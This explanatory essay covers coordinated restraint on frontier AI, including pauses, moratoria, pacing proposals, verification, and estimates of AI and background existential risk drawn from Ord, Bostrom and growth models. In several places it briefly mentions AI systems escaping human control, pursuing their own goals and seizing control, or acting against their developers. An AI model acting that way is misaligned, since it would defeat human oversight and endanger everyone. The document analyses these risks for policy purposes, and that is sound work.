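# Technological progress, coordinated restraint on AI, and catastrophic risk

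## The three questions and the concepts behind them

Coordinated restraint on artificial intelligence is an agreement among the actors able to build more powerful AI to stop or slow down together, for a time or indefinitely. It concerns frontier AI (the most capable general systems at a given time) and above all superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically all cognitive tasks). People who favour restraint fear that such systems could escape human control, or could help someone attack with engineered diseases or computer viruses. At worst, they fear an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

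Other technologies would keep advancing under an agreement to restrain AI. Biologists would keep learning how to alter pathogens, and chips would keep getting cheaper. States would also still have their nuclear weapons. This raises three questions. How much catastrophic risk would restraint on AI remove? Does progress in other technologies make such restraint easier or harder to reach and keep? Does that effect on restraint change whether faster progress raises or lowers the total risk?

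The last question depends heavily on the one before it. Suppose better satellites and traceable chips let two suspicious governments check on each other for the first time. Faster progress might then lower the total risk, even if it also brought new dangers. But if cheaper computing mainly helps people build forbidden systems in secret, faster progress adds new dangers and also makes restraint harder to enforce.

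### What an agreement would restrain

Two people who want "a pause on AI" may want different things. A proposal is definite only if it specifies whom it binds, what it forbids, at what level of capability the restrictions begin, and how long they last.

The parties could be a few companies in one country, companies across allied countries, or rival states. Whether they must include China is disputed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could learn less from American models and proven methods. It concludes that the United States could slow down and probably keep its lead, without necessarily needing an agreement with China. This supports a slowdown better than a long stop. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*,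 cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that if the leader stopped advancing, its closest rival would catch up in roughly twelve months. These figures are judgments and could be off by a good deal. If they are roughly right, the leader can stop alone for about a year before its rival catches up, and a longer stop would need the rival to take part.

The agreement could forbid training new models, researching better methods, producing chips, or deploying finished models. A rule that only delays deployment leaves laboratories free to build stronger systems in private, and ChinaTalk does not count it as slowing AI. Inspectors would also have to check different things under each rule. In Gan's comparison, a full pause requires them to check that nobody uses compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI) to train or improve a model. If laboratories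 must do their research with an older model, inspectors need to know which model the researchers use. A cap on the monthly danger requires outside assessors to estimate that danger.

Capability is hard to write into a treaty because there is no agreed scale for it. OpenAI wants to base thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare across laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Compute is easier to count, but any limit on chips gradually becomes less effective because of algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute.

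Proposals also differ in ambition. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports how Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. He considers a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the easiest. Testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, is harder. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop improved versions of themselves, is harder still, and a substantial limit on the overall rate of AI development is the hardest. The last two would directly slow the growth of AI capability, while the first two might not affect it.

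### Bans, moratoria, pauses and a slower pace

A ban forbids an activity indefinitely. A moratorium also stops the activity, but its parties consider it an open question whether to allow the activity, and the moratorium ends only if someone decides to end it. A pause ends by default, at a set time or when a set condition holds. Under a slower pace, development continues.

The philosopher Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, prefers a moratorium on superintelligence to a pause. According to the show's summary of his interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, recorded in July 2026, a pause implies that development resumes automatically, whereas a moratorium obliges society to find a compelling case for lifting it. On this view, humanity has established neither that superintelligence would be safe nor that anyone has the legitimacy to create it. A pause puts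 the burden of proof on the people who are still worried when it runs out. They must win a new decision to extend it, perhaps against companies that have spent the whole time preparing to restart.

According to the same summary, a moratorium could backfire by provoking a backlash, letting compute accumulate, or leaving many actors just below the threshold, ready to race once it lifts. It could also become easier to maintain over time, as it becomes normal and discourages speculative investment. Nobody has evidence from AI to show which tendency would be stronger. The risk of a race afterward seems at least as bad for a pause, since everyone can prepare for a published end date. Pauses and moratoriums are also not always easy to distinguish in practice. A pause that ends only when researchers prove some demanding safety property could outlast a moratorium that a new government can quickly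 lift.

Most company leaders who speak of "pacing" mean the slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that pacing means companies should take adequate time to make their models safe and outside evaluators should confirm that they have, not that training or technical progress should halt. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains that he favours checkpoints. Once a model reached a defined level of capability, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further or deploying it. Such a checkpoint works like a conditional pause on one developer at a time. How much it slows the field depends on how hard the evidence is to produce.

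### Measuring danger over time

Economists who model these choices describe danger by a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative risk, H, and the probability of a catastrophe within the period is 1 − e^(−H). In Gan's example, a hazard rate of 1 percent a month for a year makes H = 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability is 1 − e^(−0.12), about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because a catastrophe can happen only once, so each month's risk applies only if it has not happened already. Over ten years the same rate makes H = 1.2 and the probability about 70 percent.

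Nobody has measured a hazard rate of 1 percent, but the number is close to an example from the AI Futures Project, which suggests capping the existential risk that each frontier company may impose per month at about that level. Even under this cap, if five companies each used their whole allowance and their hazards added up, H would reach 0.6 in a year and the probability of catastrophe would be about 45 percent.

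Because hazards add, the total hazard is the sum of the hazard from AI and background risk, meaning catastrophic risk from other sources such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If, to use invented numbers, AI contributed 0.12 in a year and background risk 0.03, perfect restraint would lower the total from 0.15 to 0.03, leaving only the background risk. This calculation is too simple if AI would have helped lower background risk, for example by speeding up the search for vaccines.

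How a risk accrues also matters. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk from transition risk. State risk accrues for as long as the world stays in a given condition. A family living on a flood plain faces this kind of risk, because each additional winter there brings another chance of a flood. Transition risk comes from taking a new technological step. It resembles the risk of surgery, which a patient faces once, during the operation, however long she waited for it.

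Gan applies both ideas to AI and calls transition risk "step hazard". A model in use can act against its developers' intentions in any month, so its risk grows with time. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, carries a step hazard that depends on how far capability advances, regardless of speed. A slowdown alone therefore increases total risk, because it adds months of state risk without reducing the step hazard. A pause removes the step hazard while it lasts, but existing models keep running and adding state risk.

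Suppose, again with invented numbers, that existing models add 0.005 to cumulative risk each month and the next step in capability adds 0.10. Taking the step after ten months gives a total of 0.15. Waiting another ten months raises the total to 0.20 if the risk of the step stays the same, so the delay lowers the total only if people use it to cut that risk by more than 0.05. Amodei dismisses the 2023 calls for a pause on this ground, arguing that the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He believes today's models are different, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Gan accepts this as a reason for optimism but points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

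Restraint on AI would leave other transition risks in place. Bostrom later called the general worry the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some future invention may devastate civilisation by default.

### Kinds of acceleration

Acceleration is faster movement along a path of technological development. It is sector-neutral if every technology speeds up equally. If all research ran twice as fast, vaccines, pathogens, chips and satellites would arrive in the same order as before, each in half the time. Speeding up a single technology changes the order. Differential technological development is the attempt to change the order by speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones.

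AI is currently accelerating progress very unevenly across fields. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. Biology or materials science may speed up later, by more or by less.

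An acceleration can also be temporary or permanent. If research ran at double speed for five years and then returned to its old pace, the world would make ten years of progress in five, and every later invention would arrive five years early. If the doubling were permanent, an invention due in 20 years would arrive ten years early, and one due in 40 years would arrive 20 years early. The difference matters for forecasts about AI. Ord doubts that self-improving AI will set off an intelligence explosion, but he takes the possibility of a temporary speed-up seriously and thinks even this could add to the danger.

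Elections follow a calendar, and governments need time to negotiate treaties and come to trust each other. So even a sector-neutral acceleration, which doesn't change the order of inventions, gives negotiators less time between inventions, unless technology also speeds up their work.

### What coordination requires

Coordination capacity is the ability of rival actors to agree on restraint, check that everyone keeps to it, and respond when someone breaks it. It has four parts: shared understanding, bargaining, verification and enforcement. Strength in one does not make up for the absence of another. For example, even perfect inspections do not help if governments disagree about whether there is any danger.

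Shared understanding means that the rivals see roughly the same threat. Ord expects it to grow if AI advances gradually, because increasingly capable systems would make an abstract and controversial danger visible. A sudden jump in capability would not give governments the chance to learn about the danger in this way.

Bargaining is the search for terms that each side prefers to no deal. Amodei makes this kind of argument for a speed limit on self-improvement. He writes that a country would lose relatively little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and he compares the limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with its deterrent.

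Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Ord's favourite precedent is the disposal of nuclear bombers, which the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce in number. Someone thought of sawing the aircraft in half on the runway and dragging the halves apart, so that the other side's spy planes could see the damage. Ord grants that verifying a deal on AI may be impossible, but he complains that many people conclude this after less than a day's thought. The precedent shows that patience can produce unexpected methods, but it is weaker as a guide to AI because a spy plane cannot tell what a data centre is computing.

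Enforcement is how the other parties respond to a breach. It depends on the response window, which is the time a party has to act between discovering a breach and the breach becoming decisive. In AI this window may be short. According to Amodei in WPXI, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If inspectors took a year to notice a secret training run, the violator could already have taken the lead.

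The more an agreement's parties want to break it, the more of this machinery it needs. Ord points out that between 1880 and 1920 intellectuals of every kind discussed eugenics, and would have expected their descendants to use any power to redesign people. People now have that power, and almost nobody uses it. Ord credits a change in morals, since no inspectors police the laboratories. He thinks a similar norm could form against the most reckless AI research. That norm would have to withstand much stronger temptation, since Anthropic alone raised 81 billion dollars when it went public in November 2026, and cloned humans never had a comparable market.

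### Where matters stand in December 2026

Amodei's September essay, which links to a July open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where antitrust law stands in the way. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a handful of laboratories in one country would be writing the rules for everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI went further on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls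 stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but he outlines a law that would include speed limits on self-improvement, and Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI would leave the standards to an agreement among laboratories, as Diario TI notes, and does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

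The US government has refused to slow AI development. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Donald Trump has declared the country opposed to "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he concedes that the technology needs watching. Some members of Congress disagree; Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. The administration has opened a dialogue with China on the risks. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September on a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release. After the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to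 keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, but VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened the rules on remote access to advanced chips, despite Chinese protests reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). None of the understandings announced so far limits how capable a system either country may build. The two presidents are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

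## What danger is left if nobody builds more powerful AI

The total risk of catastrophe has three parts: the transition risk of building more powerful AI, the state risk from existing models, and background risk from everything else. If everyone able to build more powerful AI agreed to stop, and kept the agreement, that would suspend the transition risk but not the state risk. The agreement wouldn't ban pathogens or missiles, but it could raise or lower the background risk by changing how quickly people invent new weapons and new defences.

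### The AI that people already have

Existing models can contribute to a catastrophe if someone uses one to plan an attack, or if a model does something its operator never authorised. Armed forces that rely on AI could also unintentionally upset the balance between nuclear powers.

Engineered diseases are the clearest example of the danger from misuse. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 update to his book on existential risk, Ord warns that language models make it easier for malicious people to learn how to engineer and release a new pathogen. He sees this as adding to an existing danger, because biotechnology was already spreading to people with less skill and simpler laboratories. Very few people want to start a catastrophic pandemic, but the more people who could, the greater the chance that one of them wants to. An agreement not to build stronger models wouldn't reverse the increase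 in that number that today's models have already caused.

The number could even keep growing, because developers can improve a model after training it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists methods such as better prompting, access to software tools, and "scaffolding", which is software built around a model to help it work through longer tasks. It cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that such improvements triple efficiency each year, though the estimate is rough and more than a year old. An agreement that banned only the training of larger models would still allow this work, so the state risk from existing AI could rise under it.

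McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, thought that the AI systems of his time were too weak to cause an existential catastrophe by themselves. He had in mind GPT-3, an early language model, and argued that a dangerous system might need to understand scientific papers, plan and interpret experiments, and predict how people will behave. Models have since improved a great deal at such tasks, so his conclusion can't be assumed to hold for the models of 2026. The best-known estimates of existential risk don't list existing AI as a separate source.

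### How large the background risk is

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord gave his personal estimates of the chance that various dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. These are the figures that McAleese and the forum writer MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, report from the book:

| Source of the catastrophe | Ord's 2020 estimate for the next 100 years |
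|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers of human origin | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers of human origin, such as nanotechnology and permanent dystopia | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |

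The entry for nuclear war may look surprisingly low because it covers only a war that permanently ends humanity's prospects, and Ord knew of no established way in which the arsenals of the time could do that. The chance of a nuclear war that kills hundreds of millions of people is presumably much higher. If we care about such catastrophes too, the background risk is greater than the table shows.

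McAleese adds up the risks from new technologies other than AI: engineered pandemics, unforeseen dangers and the "other" group. Assuming they are independent, he gets a total risk of about 8 percent for the century, against 10 percent for AI. Background state risks, such as nuclear war and asteroid strikes, add only about 0.3 percent. So on Ord's figures, nearly all of the non-AI risk comes from things that people have not invented yet, and an agreement that covers only AI lets people go on inventing them.

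If all the dangers in the table are independent, the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is about 18 percent, or about 9 percent without the entry for AI. Perfect restraint throughout the century would therefore cut the risk roughly in half, assuming that the AI entry covers only systems nobody has built yet and that restraint doesn't change the other risks.

That result is fragile because, as Ord warned, each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If the true figures were 1 in 30 for AI and 1 in 10 for engineered pandemics, the total would still be about 18 percent, but restraint would bring it down only to 15 percent. If they were instead 3 in 10 for AI and 1 in 90 for engineered pandemics, restraint would bring the total down from about 35 percent to 7 percent. So even if Ord's estimates are off by no more than a factor of three, restraint on AI could remove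 anywhere from a sixth to four-fifths of the risk.

MichaelA finds Ord's margin of a factor of three surprisingly narrow for such a subject, and thinks that even the order of magnitude may be uncertain. He also points out that Ord never says exactly what "unaligned AI" includes. It might mean only systems that pursue their own goals and seize control, or also systems that obey a malicious owner. The difference matters here because people can already misuse existing models. If Ord's 1 in 10 includes misuse, restraint would not remove all of that risk. If it leaves misuse out, the total risk from AI is higher than 1 in 10, and some of the extra risk would continue under an agreement.

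Other people's estimates differ widely. McAleese cites a 2014 survey in which experts put the chance that machines with human-level abilities would cause an existential catastrophe at 18 percent on average, and another in which the median expert gave a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a survey that asked AI experts about the chance of human extinction within five years. The answers ran from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that governments should not rely on such forecasts at all. If every estimate contains some error, the danger at the top of a ranking like Ord's is probably overestimated, because an error that raises an estimate also makes it more likely to rank first. In Ord's table that danger is AI.

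These objections are good reasons not to base a treaty on the number 10 or 8. But they are equally good reasons to doubt anyone who is sure that AI makes up nearly all of the risk, or hardly any of it.

In his 2024 update, Ord judged that the existential risk from climate change had fallen since 2020. Emissions were no longer heading for the worst of the standard scenarios, and climate scientists had narrowed their likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5 degrees to 2.5–4 degrees. Nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals was two years from expiring, and a foundation that had supplied about 45 percent of the funding for work on nuclear peace had stopped funding it. The picture for pandemics was mixed. Scientists had produced several Covid vaccines within a year, compared with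 a previous record of ten years, but governments had spent little on preparing for the next pandemic, and some laboratories were still making pathogens more dangerous to study them.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Most of the background risk in Ord's table comes from future inventions, including some that nobody can yet describe. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity is good at drawing balls but cannot put them back. It has not drawn a black one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

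His main example is the atomic bomb. Building one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Physicists discovered this difficulty rather than choosing it. If anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, governments could not have kept the method secret for long or confiscated all the glass. Some of the people who learned it would have destroyed cities.

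Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He sets the threshold for devastation below existential catastrophe, at the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

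The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. States cannot watch their citizens closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something forbidden. No authority can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. Many people pursue their own interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

A technology could devastate such a world in four ways. First, it might make mass destruction so easy that those few people can carry it out, as in the story of the battery and the glass. Second, it might give powerful states a reason to cause destruction. Nuclear weapons would have been far more dangerous in the Cold War if each side could have wiped out the other's missiles by striking first, because either side might then have attacked out of fear. Third, it might give millions of people a reason to do slightly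 harmful things that add up to a disaster. Burning fuel would have had this effect if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide. Fourth, it might carry a danger that even careful and well-coordinated people overlook. In 1954 American scientists expected a bomb test to yield about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had misunderstood how one of the bomb's ingredients would behave.

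Bostrom counts a race to build superintelligence among the cases where powerful actors have bad incentives. The leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to a more reckless rival. Coordinated restraint would deal with this danger directly, by changing what the leader can expect its rivals to do. But if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, restraint on AI alone cannot make the world safe, because AI is only one of the technologies that could cause a catastrophe. An agreement about training runs does nothing about a cheap method for making a deadly virus, and inspectors who know how to find data centres may be of little use for finding a small biology laboratory.

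Bostrom thinks ending all invention everywhere is unrealistic. Even if it were possible, it would leave humanity in permanent stagnation, which he counts as an existential catastrophe in itself. He instead favours giving up particular lines of research, such as the use of lasers to enrich uranium, which could make nuclear energy slightly cheaper but also make bombs easier to build.

### Objections to the hypothesis and its remedy

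Bostrom treats it as an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. Civilisation has survived a great many inventions, but this is weaker evidence against a black ball than it seems, for two reasons. If a civilisation had drawn one, it might not be around to consider the evidence. Later inventions also tend to be more powerful than earlier ones, so the fact that we survived ploughs and telephones tells us little about whether we would survive engineered viruses.

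Another difficulty is that the words "at some point" set no date. The hypothesis could be true because of an invention a thousand years away, in which case it would have little bearing on what governments should do this century. Ord's figures, whatever their faults, do refer to a definite period.

A more interesting objection is that an invention's danger depends partly on what else people have already invented. Nielsen (2024) makes this point in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, when he asks whether people will discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let an ordinary small group do catastrophic damage. A pathogen that would devastate one population is harmless to another that is already immune, and long-range missiles are less of a threat if a working shield comes first. If every dangerous invention has an antidote, the world might survive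 by finding the antidotes early enough, without extraordinary controls.

Bostrom accepts part of this. He agrees that protective technology can close vulnerabilities, and he endorses speeding it up relative to dangerous technology. The disagreement is about dangers that have no affordable antidote. Nielsen calls these dominant recipes for ruin, and finds it plausible that some kind of self-replicating machine or organism would be one. He expects people to discover recipes for ruin if science continues under its present institutions, but admits that this belief rests on intuition and that intuitions vary with training. He suspects that physicists and chemists worry more than economists because they have a better sense of how much destructive potential nature may hide. Economists could reply that they have a better sense of how people respond to danger, but neither intuition is an argument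 that should persuade the other side.

Bostrom's remedy has attracted more criticism than his diagnosis. He argues that protecting the world from black balls in general would require policing that can stop almost anyone from committing mass murder, and global governance strong enough to stop states from using such technologies. He illustrates the policing with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones and AI checks the recordings for signs of an attack. He calculates that this system would cost 140 dollars per person per year, or less than 1 percent of world output.

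Bostrom's plan might replace one existential risk with another. Governments have killed millions of their own citizens with much weaker tools than this world government would have. It would have no rival to restrain it, and its opponents would have no foreign country to flee to. If bad rulers captured it, they might keep it forever, and a permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe by the definition used here.

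Bostrom mentions most of this himself. He warns that a world government would be a single point of failure and that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and he declines to say whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. In a discussion of the essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a commenter argues that critics often misread Bostrom, and that he calls mass surveillance necessary only in the narrow case where a single malicious use of some biological discovery could kill billions of people. This is a fair account of what Bostrom wrote, but the practical worry remains because he also argues that the world may have to build the surveillance system before anyone knows whether that case will arise.

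Bostrom argues for preparing early because the warning may be too short. A surveillance system would take years to build, and the time between a discovery and its misuse could be days. He also doesn't expect states to act simply because they can see a danger. Both superpowers accepted during the Cold War that nuclear weapons could annihilate them, but decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Covid partly supports him. Ord had expected humanity to unite against a clear and present danger, but found that the unity lasted a few months before people split along the usual political and national lines. This is a good argument for preparing early, but a much weaker one for building a surveillance system, since governments could also monitor disease outbreaks or restrict access to machines that make DNA. Bostrom himself suggests starting with partial measures of this kind.

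### Would more powerful AI have protected us?

Restraint on AI has so far looked useful but incomplete, but McAleese sets out an argument that it would give up the world's best protection against other dangers. He thinks an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that does not itself threaten humanity, could eliminate all other existential risks. In this argument, people face one dangerous transition if they build it first, but if they wait, they may have to survive engineered pandemics and nanotechnology and then face the transition to superintelligence anyway.

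AI has already helped biology. Ord notes that biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins when he wrote his book, and that AlphaFold, an AI system built by DeepMind, has since raised the number to 200 million. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect more advanced AI to bring medical breakthroughs, and tools that help people cooperate and govern well, which might make wars less likely.

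MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI would also speed up the invention of dangers. They think AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and they expect this to include new biological weapons, swarms of armed drones and weapons nobody has thought of yet. People would not think or negotiate ten times faster to match. To illustrate this, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led them to a much riskier course. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that human decisions would struggle to keep up with faster progress, but they don't claim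 that faster progress would be worse overall.

Nielsen adds that alignment does not solve this problem, because a perfectly obedient superintelligence in the hands of a doomsday cult would help the cult. He also expects superintelligence to speed up the discovery of recipes for ruin, though he grants that experiments take time and that intelligence alone cannot remove every obstacle. In Bostrom's terms, powerful AI would let people draw balls from the urn much faster. Restraint would slow them down, which would benefit even people who do not fear the AI itself.

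AI could also raise or lower the risk of war. It might help rivals find terms that both prefer to fighting. But Bostrom cites research suggesting that advances in sensors, drones and AI are making it easier to find and destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons, especially when the enemy has few of them. That would bring the world closer to a situation where striking first is advantageous.

Whether we should regret the lost protection depends partly on how much of it requires frontier AI. Ord is most enthusiastic about two defences against pandemics: genetic sequencing that can spot an unknown pathogen in a patient or in waste water, and cleaner indoor air through better filters and ultraviolet light that kills germs. Neither needs a superintelligence, and Ord thinks that research on them systematically favours defence over attack. AlphaFold is a specialised system, so an agreement about the most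 capable general systems could leave such tools alone. The critic's argument is strongest for dangers that have no specialised defence, but faster invention would also bring those dangers closer.

Ord's figures allow a rough comparison. Suppose, generously, that an aligned superintelligence would remove every other risk on its first day. Over one century, this would remove at most about 9 percentage points of background risk, while the attempt to build it would add about 10 points of AI risk. These amounts are so close that errors in the figures could easily make either one larger. Building soon looks much worse. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, since researchers had done so little work on alignment. The critic's best point is that the background risk would keep adding up over many centuries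 if nothing reduced it.

### Removing, reducing and postponing risk

People who say that restraint "cuts" the risk from AI may mean that it removes the risk, reduces it, or postpones it. McAleese assumes that building superintelligence carries a 50 percent risk, and guesses that each year of alignment research would lower it by about one percentage point. He calls both numbers very uncertain. If they were right, a ten-year pause would reduce the risk by ten points and postpone the remaining 40. If researchers learned nothing during the pause, it would postpone all 50. Restraint would remove the risk only if it never ended, and a moratorium lasts only until someone lifts or breaks it.

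None of the three happens automatically for existing AI. The state risk from existing AI falls only if people withdraw dangerous models or guard them better. They can do that with or without an agreement on stronger models, but nobody can recall a model that anyone has been able to download.

Restraint would postpone some of the background risk, because people would reach some dangerous inventions later without AI. This delay has some value. Bostrom observes that many people would prefer even an unavoidable disaster to come after their own lifetimes, and that a delay can also reduce the risk by giving a defence time to arrive first. But defences may also arrive later without AI. If a vaccine and the pathogen it protects against both arrive ten years late, the world gains ten years but is no better protected when the pathogen arrives.

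How long the world can safely delay superintelligence depends on the other risks it faces in the meantime. McAleese calculates from Ord's figures that if the only other risks were nuclear war, environmental damage and natural disasters, the world could wait a thousand years without much added danger, since these risks total about 0.003 percent a year. He does not recommend waiting that long, because somebody would probably invent another dangerous technology first.

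## How total risk depends on the speed of progress

Because other technologies would keep advancing under an agreement to restrain AI, total risk depends partly on how quickly the world moves from one level of technology to the next. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that speeding up progress equally in every sector usually lowers the chance that people ever cause an existential catastrophe, even if it makes the next few decades more dangerous. If they are right, slowing all technology is a poor way to protect the distant future. Slowing only AI is a different proposal, and their result is less relevant to it than some readers suppose.

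The first version of this argument, Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019, revised 2020), models a society that can direct its research toward consumption or safety. He and the economist Philip Trammell later built a simpler model that takes the path of technology as given. The equations and simulation below come from their version of 7 December 2024, and most of the parameter values are illustrative assumptions.

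### Risk from what people can already do

Suppose first that all risk is state risk. Let A be the level of technology, meaning everything people can do at a given stage, whether harmful or protective, and let δ(A) be the hazard rate at that level. If the newest inventions protect people more than they endanger them, the hazard rate falls as A rises.

Cumulative risk is then H = ∫ δ(A) dt. Technology passes through each level once on its way up, so we can also add up the risk level by level. Let s(A) = dA/dt be the speed of progress at level A. The world spends dA/s(A) years crossing a thin band of technology of width dA, and each of those years carries a hazard of δ(A). Adding up all the bands from today's level upward gives

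H = ∫ δ(A) / s(A) dA.

Because the speed is in the denominator, crossing any band twice as fast halves the risk from that band. As an invented example, suppose a dangerous band of technology takes 100 years to cross and carries an average hazard of 0.2 percent a year. Then H = 0.2, and the chance of a catastrophe is about 18 percent. If people cross the band in 50 years, H = 0.1 and the chance is just under 10 percent.

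People living through such an acceleration might well think it was a mistake, because they would see the hazard rate climb faster. But they would also get past the peak sooner, which matters more for total risk. The argument holds only if the world stays on the same path. If technology briefly jumped to a more dangerous level and then fell back, the jump would add risk.

It also requires H to be finite. If later technology never becomes safe enough, H is infinite and a catastrophe is certain eventually. A temporary acceleration can't change that, but it may make the catastrophe happen sooner, which would matter a great deal to the people alive at the time. A permanent acceleration might make an infinite H finite. So in this model, faster progress along the same path either lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens or leaves it unchanged.

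Permanent stagnation is the opposite case. If technology stops at a level where the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving a century is e^(−0.1), or about 90 percent, but it falls to about 37 percent over a millennium and about 1 in 22,000 over ten thousand years. At any positive hazard rate that never falls, the chance of survival eventually approaches zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly danger might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened often enough, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe. Aschenbrenner concludes in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety."

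The mathematics is correct, but how long a stagnant world would last depends on how dangerous existing technology is. The hazard rate of 0.1 percent is close to a figure that the economist Nicholas Stern used in his 2007 review of climate change. McAleese's total for background state risks, about 0.003 percent a year, is more than thirty times lower. At McAleese's rate, the chance of surviving a millennium is 97 percent, and it takes about 33,000 years to fall to 37 percent. This estimate is probably too low for this purpose, since it leaves out the engineered pathogens and AI systems that people can already make. Still, someone who believes the estimate can accept that permanent stagnation is fatal without worrying much about a fifty-year pause.

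The model also assumes that the hazard rate stays constant if technology stops advancing. But even without new inventions, governments could make the world safer by dismantling warheads, improving relations, or building more vaccine factories. They would, however, have to keep making it safer forever to bring the hazard rate close enough to zero.

### Why wealth might bring safety

Nothing so far gives a reason to expect later technology to be safer. If technology has raised the hazard rate throughout history, it may seem naive to hope that the trend will reverse. The philosopher David Thorstad made this point in 2022. People who believe both that existential risk is high today and that humanity may have a very long future have to assume that the danger is temporary. This assumption is called the "time of perils" hypothesis, and Thorstad objected that its supporters had mostly asserted it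 without a strong defence.

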